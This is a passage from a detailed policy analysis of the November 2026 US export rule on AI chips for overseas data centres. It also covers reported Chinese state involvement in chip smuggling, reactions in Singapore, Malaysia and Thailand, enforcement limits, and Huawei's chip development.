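| An approved packaging company confirms the number of transistors | Available | Removed |

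To join the approved list, a designer has to apply to BIS and satisfy a committee of US officials. The two routes that BIS removed depended on the chip, so they required no such review of the designer's business.

### Chinese designs through third countries

Suppose a company in Shanghai sets up a front company in Malaysia with a local owner on paper. The front company sends TSMC a design for a processor with 28 billion transistors. Before November, once an approved packaging company had confirmed that the transistor count was below the limit, TSMC could ship the chips to Malaysia without a licence. The Shanghai company could collect them there and link thousands together.

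The designer's location alone now rules out that route. Either TSMC would have to apply for a licence or the front company would have to seek approval from BIS, and American officials could then ask who was behind the front company. The Korean article describes this as the purpose of the change.

The worry has a precedent, since TSMC silicon was found in a Huawei processor in 2024. A few months later, BIS wrote that it had seen "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

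The Shanghai company could still set up its front company in a country not on the list, such as India. If it hides its ownership well, the factory can go on using all three routes. BIS could add India to the list, but probably only after someone noticed the problem.

The change also affects Chinese designers that are open about their chips. In 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi introduced a 3-nanometre processor with 19 billion transistors. That is well below the transistor limit, so a trusted packaging company could previously have cleared such a chip. Without that route, the factory would have to treat it as a data-centre chip unless BIS approved the designer. BIS could still grant licences for phone processors, but Chinese designers can no longer rely on a low transistor count alone to get their chips made at a foreign factory.

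Honest designers in the five countries have the same difficulty. According to the Korean article, the removed routes mainly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status, and packaging companies are also likely to suffer. South Korea has six of the 24 packaging companies on the approved list, including Samsung.

### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, removing the worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, the national caps and the special authorisations for data centres.

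BIS also removed the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, and a related rule that extended US authority to some weights produced abroad. This is a little awkward, because BIS justifies its chip controls by the harm a trained model could do. It has kept the hardware controls but dropped the only control that applied directly to trained models. Companies still have strong commercial reasons to guard their best weights.

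Two parts of the old rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a licence exception for companies that develop or manufacture AI hardware, which could matter a good deal to server factories in Malaysia and Thailand if they meet its conditions. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Without it, BIS might have no authority over a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil, and the new licence requirement would be easy to avoid.

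BIS also restored the requirements it set in 2023 for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The table compares the requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule would have placed on the most powerful chips with those that apply now, based only on destination.

| Destination | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Few restrictions | No licence |
| Switzerland, India | National cap | No licence |
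| Saudi Arabia | National cap | Licence, as in the 2023 rule |
| Malaysia, Brazil | National cap | Licence, unless the buyer is American |
| China | Presumption of denial | Licence, with strict review of the most powerful chips |

Nobody was enforcing the old rule before its withdrawal, and a Malaysian company that could buy H100s without a licence on 18 November needed one the next day. Gayed presents the withdrawal as one of the largest acts of deregulation in modern technology policy, which is fair as a comparison of the old and new texts, especially for American cloud companies.

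The AI Diffusion Rule ranked every country in advance, so a smuggler who moved from Malaysia to India would still have needed a licence for large orders. A short list of countries burdens fewer legitimate buyers, but smugglers can see which countries to avoid, and officials have to notice when the smugglers move.

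## The November 2026 report on China's spy agency

On 21 November 2026, two days after the new licence rule took effect, The New York Times published *China's Spies Set Sights on A.I. Chips Years Before Nvidia Scandal*, by Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes. They reported that a Chinese intelligence agency was helping with chip smuggling. Most earlier public evidence about smuggling had concerned private brokers, server makers and cloud companies.

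### A team that reports to the minister

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) set up a working team under its head, Chen Yixin, to lead a campaign against Western export restrictions, according to Nagaland Post's *China’s spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026), a news agency account of the article. The campaign had run for at least two years, so it began in late 2024 or earlier. Smugglers were operating on a large scale by early 2024, according to Gregory Allen's industry sources. The ministry may therefore have joined a trade that private smugglers had built, although its campaign could have begun before late 2024.

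The team's two tasks were to help Chinese companies acquire advanced chips, including by smuggling them into China, and to gather intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. The intelligence could help with smuggling, since smugglers need to know which distributors ask few questions and how manufacturers check on their customers. It could also help Chinese chipmakers identify the foreign parts and machines they most need to replace.

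*NYT*, an account by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes the team's job as supporting work against the "blockade", which includes US export restrictions. Chinese officials call this work "counter-blockade". The team reports directly to Chen, according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. That suggests he considered it important.

The November rule's data centre control does little against the kind of smuggling Buckley and Barnes described. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries matters more for such smuggling, because officials can now examine a buyer before the chips leave. But an intelligence agency would be unusually good at making a false buyer look real.

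No figure has emerged for how many chips the team helped to obtain, so the ministry could have been involved in much of the smuggling that researchers have estimated, or very little of it.

### The party commission

Buckley and Barnes described the ministry's campaign as part of President Xi Jinping's wider effort to make China technologically self-reliant and overcome foreign restrictions. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi set up in 2023, coordinates that effort. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest leadership group, runs the commission.

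The commission ranks above the government ministries, and its budget and plans are secret, as Anadolu Ajansı notes. Its job is to coordinate work on technology among ministries, companies and research institutes. In May 2026 Ding toured energy and computing facilities in and around Beijing and called computing power an important measure of a country's overall strength, according to a Xinhua report that 陳 cites.

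This makes the ministry's campaign part of a national policy, but it doesn't show that the commission ordered anyone to smuggle chips. The commission coordinates all of Chinese science and technology, so it could easily have set a broad goal and left the methods to others.

Smuggling could be part of China's drive for self-reliance, even though a company with a smuggled Nvidia chip still depends on Nvidia. Beijing could see foreign chips as a way to keep its AI companies competitive until Chinese factories can supply the chips they need.

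### What Chen Yixin has written

Chen became minister in late 2022, around the time of the first US controls on AI chips. In April 2026 he published an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory and policy, calling for a deeper "counter-blockade" struggle, more AI innovation and industrial development, and breakthroughs in key technologies. 陳 reports that Chen also wanted to solve the problem of technologies that China cannot get by asking, buying or begging.

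Xi had used almost the same words in a 2018 speech to Chinese scientists, to argue that China had to develop such technologies itself. Chen may have meant only that his ministry should protect and support that research. But because he runs a spy agency, he could also have meant that it should use espionage to get technology that nobody will sell to China.

Chen had written in similar terms in a party publication in 2025, when he complained that some countries were trying everything to strangle China in critical technologies and compared the rivalry between the great powers to close combat.

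In September 2026 Chen wrote a separate article for the journal of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six major risks from AI and criticised foreign export controls. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit security flaws. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

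That article suggests a motive for the chip campaign. If Chen believes that American models can quickly find many weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure, he has good reason to want Chinese models that can do the same, and training them takes a lot of computing power. His worry is similar to that of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which lists cyber-espionage among its reasons for keeping the chips from China.

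Alex Joske, who studies Chinese intelligence at the consultancy Garnaut Global, told The New York Times that Chen was signalling to party leaders and his own agency that he had made AI competition with the United States a long-term priority. Ministers everywhere like to show that they are working on what their leader cares about, so Chen's articles are better evidence of his priorities than of what his agents have done.

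### Unnamed officials and public documents

Chen's articles show that he considers overcoming foreign technology restrictions part of his ministry's work. The newspaper relied mainly on officials for the rest of its story, which is that he set up a team that reports to him and has helped companies smuggle chips.

Buckley and Barnes interviewed serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, most of whom they did not name. Anyone who knows about a secret Chinese team has obvious reasons to hide how they found out, so the anonymity is not suspicious in itself. Because the officials came from three regions, it is less likely that one government invented the story. But intelligence services share information, so officials in several countries may have been repeating the same original report. Some may also have wanted to build support for tougher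 controls.

Public court documents don't settle the matter. Another Taiwanese news article, *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈* (范, 2026), reports that the US Justice Department has not named the ministry as a defendant in its published smuggling cases or concluded that the ministry directed a sale. The Super Micro indictment, for example, alleges that the smugglers used thousands of non-working dummy servers to fool the company's own stock checks and US inspectors. People hoping to make a fortune from selling servers could have organised such an elaborate deception without a spy agency's help.

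Prosecutors may also have left the ministry out of a case to protect secret sources, or because they could prove a breach of export law without mentioning it. The lack of a charge is therefore only weak evidence against the newspaper's account. An indictment linking the ministry to a particular shipment would be much stronger evidence for the account.

China's denial of the espionage allegations around Nvidia covers the claim that Alice Huang was a spy. It does not directly address the working team, and the ministry has not commented on the team either. Intelligence agencies seldom discuss their operations, so the ministry's silence is little evidence either way.

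### Alice Huang's part

Nobody has established that Alice Huang took part in the ministry's chip campaign. Even if US officials are right that she helped Chinese intelligence collect information about Jensen Huang, she may have had nothing to do with Chen's team or with smuggling. She had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment when it published the article.

Joske said the ministry is willing to use people as sources without telling them directly whom they are working for. Alice Huang could therefore have been useful to the ministry without knowing it. This is plausible, but it makes the allegation very hard to disprove, because even an honest denial from her would not rule it out.

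Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States introduced the chip controls. On 22 November he told CNN that the affair looked to him more like large-scale evasion of the controls than a shocking spy story, according to *美前國安顧問：輝達看似規避晶片管制 難說有法律風險* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). Sullivan was talking about Nvidia, Megaspeed and Alice Huang, so his remark is not evidence against the existence of Chen's team. But it is a reminder that Chinese companies wanted the chips badly enough to look for ways around the controls by themselves.

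### The $3.6 billion in state funding

On 20 November, a day before the article about the ministry, The New York Times published another about companies linked to Alice Huang's family and business associates. It drew on corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm. About $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding flowed through these companies, according to the Nagaland Post. The money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips.

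The figure is neither the value of the chips nor a payment to Alice Huang. Chinese governments at every level fund technology projects, so state funding alone does not show that an intelligence agency was involved. Outsiders can look up corporate filings but cannot check Strider's analysis while it remains confidential.

The newspaper also found extensive, mostly indirect links between companies associated with her family and state-owned defence contractors that supply the Chinese armed forces. It added that the available research did not establish whether the armed forces had used computing power from the data centres.

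Some other coverage was less cautious. The headline of 彭 (2026), *輝達晶片流入中國軍方！紐時揭40億美元暗網 研究目標竟是「奪台」*, states that Nvidia chips flowed to the Chinese military. The article describes an investigation by two other New York Times reporters, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano, into a $4 billion supply chain centred on Megaspeed. It quotes Mozur telling CNN that some chips had gone to a laboratory that studied how to seize Taiwan.

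Mozur's remark doesn't contradict the finding of 20 November or justify the headline, because a laboratory can do research of military value without belonging to the armed forces or giving them access to its computers. If he is right, though, the chips reached people whose work could help the Chinese armed forces, which is what the US controls are meant to prevent.

### The new rule and self-reliance

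In the 21 November article, Buckley and Barnes suggested that the new rule on overseas data centres could make self-reliance more urgent for China. They were writing five days after the rule's release, too soon to know how Chinese companies and officials would change their plans. Greater urgency would also not necessarily make China better at producing its own chips.

The article also recalled Xi's comparison, in October, of China's technological effort with the Long March. The dates matter here:

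| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 or earlier | The ministry's chip campaign begins, according to officials |
| April 2026 | Chen publishes his *Qiushi* article |
| 16 October 2026 | Xi makes the Long March comparison |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 20 November 2026 | The New York Times publishes the article on state funding |
| 21 November 2026 | The New York Times publishes the article on the ministry |

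American officials may well have known about the ministry's team before the newspaper did, and that knowledge could have influenced the rule.

Xi made his remark at a high-tech zone in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia where cheap wind and solar power and a cold climate have attracted data centres. He told managers, technicians and local staff that China was on a new Long March and that they were a "front army" of self-reliance in science and technology, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua (张, 朱 and colleagues, 2026, *有高远目标，更有耐心有定力*).

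The original Long March was a retreat that began in 1934, after the Communists failed to break an encirclement by the Kuomintang, then China's ruling party, and lost their main base. About 86,000 soldiers set out on a journey of some 12,500 kilometres, and little more than 30,000 remained after a battle at the Xiang River that first winter, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping's new Long March* (2026). The survivors reached the north-west, and the party went on to win the civil war. The story suits a government that believes it is under a technological blockade and expects to win by holding out.

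But Xi has compared many things to the Long March. *一见·感悟长征之喻* (2026), a commentary in the party newspaper 人民日报, says he applied the comparison to China's passenger jet in 2014 and to poverty reduction and spaceflight in 2016. October 2026 was also the 90th anniversary of the march's end, so he might have used the comparison regardless of what the United States was doing.

Xi asked his listeners for patience and steadiness, and listed computing among the fields in which China was already level with its rivals or ahead of them. His main worry about new industries was that everyone would rush into them at once and then abandon them. In Xinhua's account of the visit, he did not mention chips or US controls.

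Xi spoke a month before BIS released the rule, although press reports about the plan had appeared in August. His remark is good evidence that self-reliance was already a priority, but it cannot show that the rule made it more urgent.

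## Responses and enforcement after the rule

### China's protests and the Shenzhen meeting

China protested on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction (the use of US law against foreigners outside the United States), according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, because a Malaysian company may now need American permission to change how it uses chips it already owns in Malaysia.

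The commerce ministry followed that evening, accusing the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the threat came days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, which leaves more room to bargain than a specific threat would.

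China could retaliate by letting its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations lapse in January. The US suspension of the affiliates rule ends the same month, so the US could hurt China in the same way.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

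These public accounts are about how people should use AI, not who may buy or rent the chips. Chinese officials had good reason to raise the new rule in private and may well have done so, but it took effect on 19 November as planned.

### Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China

On the day of the Chinese protests, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Hopper family includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the quarter ending 25 October, and its forecast for the next quarter included none, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

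The new rule is an unlikely explanation, since it kept the policy of reviewing H200 sales to China case by case. China's import policy may explain more. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia would have little reason to send more. Jensen Huang had also lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, so his resignation may have made the sales awkward for everyone involved.

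The figure of 600,000 may be too high. Epoch AI's numbers for the Li Ming case imply a price of about $25,000 for each H100. At that price, 600,000 H200s would cost about $15 billion, six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. The gap could also exist because Nvidia sold many of the chips earlier or has not yet counted them as sales.

If it is roughly right, the chips in Hong Kong have almost as much processing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. In that case, Chinese officials were holding back a legal supply about as large as the illegal one, which seems inconsistent with the Ministry of State Security's reported help for smugglers. Beijing may want to decide which companies get foreign chips, or it may care more about the newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot sell to China under the H200 policy. Several large internet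 companies did get about 10,000 H200s each, so the import restrictions were not a complete ban.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could help the US check how companies there use AI chips, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used the country to get around them. On the same day, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS. They agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, which presumably means a more predictable way for legitimate companies in Singapore to get chips.

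Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on its trade. In 2025, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but buyers used only 1 per cent of the chips there. Companies in Singapore paid for most of the rest but had them sent directly to other countries. The new licence requirement for Singapore therefore covers far fewer chips than companies there buy from Nvidia. A chip that a Singapore company buys for a data centre in Johor needs a licence because it is going to Malaysia.

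Malaysia has more to lose. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. Malaysia therefore has strong reason not to offend any of them.

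Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the American rules. He also wanted Washington to explain the licensing process and what the rule meant for operators that serve third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it knew the requirements. Johari said nobody had given Malaysia evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules, and that he wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

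A day later, a deputy minister told parliament that the Malaysian government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Four days before the rule's release, Johari had already said that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

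Thai officials sounded the least worried. The Board of Investment, which approves incentives for foreign investors, expected no effect on Thailand because the main digital investors there are American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). That is a fair point about Amazon or Microsoft, whose shipments to Thailand need no licence, but it does not apply to Thai or Japanese operators. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that American cloud companies could gain an advantage and that data-centre costs could rise.

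Thailand's commerce ministry stressed that the United States had introduced case-by-case licensing rather than a ban, and that only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, according to bangkokbiznews. That figure is misleading, because most Nvidia chips come from factories in Taiwan but need an American licence. The ministry still worried about data-centre investment and planned to ask Washington for details. Posttoday's *สันติธาร ชี้สหรัฐคุมชิป AI* (2026) reports that Thailand's finance ministry expected that obtaining chips might take somewhat longer but saw no need to panic.

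### Megaspeed goes on the Entity List

On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Bessent had complained about the delay eleven days earlier. According to Mustaffa, American officials cited a "significant risk" that three companies listed under Malaysia would be involved in diverting advanced hardware. One of the three was Speedmatrix, the subsidiary that pledged its business as security for money from Alibaba.

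Malaysia's response could stop the seven companies from using chips they already have, whereas the Entity List restricts only what a company can receive. The trade ministry had the country's investment authority tell data-centre operators not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. A cloud company often keeps its servers in someone else's building and cannot run them without the owner's power and cooling.

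Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, had paid Megaspeed in advance for computing power and taken a claim on some assets as security. If Megaspeed cannot provide the computing power, Apex may want the chips instead. But Apex's ultimate parent is in China, so giving Apex advanced chips would require a US licence under the headquarters test. A lender can normally seize the collateral when a borrower defaults, but Apex may be unable to take the most valuable part.

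### Operators and their lenders

Between 32 and 63 per cent of data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia has links to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). The range is so wide that any forecast of the damage is doubtful, and the rule applies a stricter test than a link to China.

Banks had begun to hold back before the rule came out. On 13 November, Malaysian bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres were on hold, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The Nvidia scandal and the expectation of tighter controls must therefore explain the early slowdown. The rule then gave lenders specific reasons to ask who a project's customers would be and whether the project could get a licence.

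Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. Projects that depended heavily on Chinese customers, or had no clear way to comply, could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, now in Shanghai, said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

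Operators may never have been committed to building some of that capacity. The former manager said that they reserve large amounts of electricity in advance to fix the price, because the profit from later demand can exceed the penalty for leaving the power unused. Half of the reserved power might be for Chinese clients. If those clients withdraw, the operator can pay the penalty and cancel a building that it has planned but not built.

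Operators that already have a broad range of customers are in a better position. Malaysian data centres also host social media and online shopping, and the data-centre control exempts the part of that work that recommends videos or products. But these operators still need hardware, and tighter controls were already disrupting deliveries of Nvidia servers to the region, according to Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026).

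### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act has become less urgent since November, but it would still give the Commerce Department power over remote access itself. That power could strengthen the legal basis for applying the 90-day deadline to operators whose services have not changed. It could also let BIS restrict rentals inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. The bill would not impose either restriction by itself.

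The House passed the bill in January, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The administration had just reopened sales of the H200 when the House voted. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argued that the two developments together sent mixed signals about US goals. By late November the signals were less mixed in practice, because BIS had restricted renting and Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s, though the policy allowing those sales remained in place.

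Senator Tom Cotton introduced another proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to deal with smuggling. It would require advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it should not be.

One method of checking a chip's location is to time a signal to the chip and back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a coded question and the right answer comes back in 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

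A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because the network may be busy. The method would help BIS find out whether servers had left Malaysia, but it would not help detect a customer in Shanghai renting a chip that was still where the operator said it was.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

#### Finding the owner and measuring the computing power

Garekar expects every data centre in Singapore to need an audit of who owns its customers, directly or indirectly. Ownership is easy to establish for a well-known company like ByteDance, but much harder for a private company whose registered shareholder is a private company in another country. Some company registers do not show who ultimately benefits from the shares.

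Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to trace a company's ownership. Two years after American officials began investigating the company, C4ADS could still say only that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. Sales managers who screen customers with questionnaires won't do much better than governments and professional investigators.

The amount of computing power should be easier to establish. An operator bills each customer for the chips it rents, so an honest operator can check the 12 million threshold from its own records. BIS cannot see those records from Washington. An inspector who visits the building can count the servers, but needs contracts and network records to learn who uses them. The monthly reports that the rule requires do not provide this information, since they cover shipments to American companies in the five newly listed countries.

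#### Proving what a company knew

BIS has to prove knowledge to penalise a seller under the new control. The evidence would usually be in emails, customer checks and sales forecasts. A dishonest seller may have the same file full of customer assurances that a careful one will have.

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving a past violation in court. Under the EAR, it needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk of acting against US security or foreign policy interests. This makes the list the most practical tool against foreign operators, and it may explain why BIS threatened future export restrictions on those that miss the February deadline.

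While BIS keeps the affiliates rule suspended, a listing applies only to the companies it names, of which there were seven in the Megaspeed case. The people behind a listed company can set up another, which officials then have to find.

#### Staff and money

BIS is a small agency for enforcing the rule. In 2025 it had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. Its 2024 budget was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Congress has since given it more money, but the rule adds to its work with licences for five countries, a worldwide control on data centres and more applications from chip designers. Malaysia's 117 approved projects would be a lot of work even if only a minority had large Chinese customers.

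Companies will also need help understanding the rule. A week before its release, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, warned that the Commerce Department was emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, which made compliance more burdensome. The rule seems likely to add to that burden. Exporters normally ask BIS what an unclear term means, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, so BIS staff may have to ask them first.

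#### Help from foreign governments

Most of the evidence is outside the United States, and American officials cannot enter a data centre in Johor on their own authority. Singapore's help made the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed possible, and Wong has now offered further help. That offer is valuable, but it can cover only chips and companies in Singapore. If a Singapore company has chips delivered directly to another country, Singapore can examine the company's paperwork, but the other country's government controls access to the chips.

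Foreign police also apply their own laws. According to Tham, Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang ended with a ban on returning and a stern warning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information. A breach of American export rules is not automatically a crime in Singapore, so prosecutors there need an offence under local law, such as fraud or a false customs declaration.

For its part, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Super Micro case, according to Garekar. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments have since agreed to keep communicating about that case and Megaspeed. Johari's request for manifests points to the same problem. Malaysia wants evidence before it acts, and Washington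 may be reluctant to share evidence that comes from intelligence sources.

The United States can offer faster licences to countries that help and threaten those that "tolerate evasion". Malaysia's quick action against Megaspeed suggests that this pressure works when American officials have named a company. It is less likely to make governments keep searching for companies that nobody has named. Malaysia's proposed law on monitoring data centres could do more if it gave local inspectors their own reason to check who uses the chips.

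### Too weak, too broad or too costly

Critics who want tighter controls can point out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, a gap the Carnegie Endowment had warned about in May. The best defence of the rule is that BIS could act on chips abroad without waiting for Congress, and that American officials can at least subpoena a provider in Texas, which makes domestic rentals easier to monitor. But training a model in Texas rather than Johor does not make it less useful to its owner.

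China objects that the rule interferes with ordinary business. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered such criticism in advance by committing, in its press release, to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The threshold and the exemption for recommender systems partly bear out that commitment, but they do not help a Chinese carmaker that wants a thousand chips for crash simulations, or an Indonesian university that has no Chinese customers and still needs a licence. These users' access to chips depends on how quickly and generously officials decide applications.

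Complaints about the rule's burden concern both foreign operators and American suppliers. Operators outside the United States face delays that their American competitors avoid, and Garekar sees a tension with Washington's wider technology diplomacy in Southeast Asia. American suppliers have to make more checks and could lose customers, including to Huawei if buyers find Chinese chips good enough. The Thai finance ministry predicts only somewhat longer waits for operators, which could prove right if BIS processes licences promptly. That prediction would probably be less reassuring to a cloud company that had to wait six months for chips when Microsoft did not have to wait.

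## China's own AI chips under the controls

By late 2026, Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because demand in China exceeded what it could make, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Foreign cloud companies waiting for American licences therefore could not simply buy from Huawei instead. Huawei designs its own chips, but it is short of fast memory and depends on factories that cannot buy the best machines. American controls contribute to both problems.

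### Self-reliance before 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the first AI chip controls. In 2014 the government set up a chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion). A second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025.

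Progress was slow. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16 per cent, by value, of the chips the country used in 2020. Chinese-owned companies made only about 6 per cent, and foreign companies' plants in China made the other 10 per cent. Some of the investment was wasted. A $20 billion factory project in Wuhan, for example, collapsed before it had sold any chips.

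US pressure on individual companies also began earlier. Huawei launched its first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, and TSMC made it until the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei then needed a Chinese factory. In July 2022, three months before the first AI chip rule, TechInsights found that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made a simple 7-nanometre chip.

### Designing the chips

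Design is the step where China depends least on others. A 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei's plans assumed that the company accounts for about 80 per cent of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips. Huawei's rivals include Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba and Baidu. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, chips from several Chinese designers could run it on the first day. Until then only Nvidia's chips had been ready so quickly for a new model, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

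Chinese chip designers still use American design software. In May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers that they needed licences to sell it to China, then dropped the requirement in July during trade talks.

Huawei's chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's. The table gives each chip's peak computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e) and how fast it can fetch data from memory.

| Chip | On sale from | Computing power (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
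|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 8 |

By this measure Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is weaker than the 910C it replaces. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 950, because the unit is based on an 8-bit format that the 910C cannot use directly, so Epoch AI used 16-bit figures for the 910C. The 950 also handles 4-bit numbers, which many companies now use to run models, but Nvidia's lead is even larger in that format. Its B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations a second, nearly seven times the 950's 2 quadrillion.

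The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar as the 950DT, and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, noted the faster schedule but still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030, because Nvidia is improving its chips too.

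### Making the chips at SMIC

Many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC despite the ban. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained roughly $500 million worth of silicon through the Chinese designer Sophgo. Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the smallest features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead uses an older type of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes. Every extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

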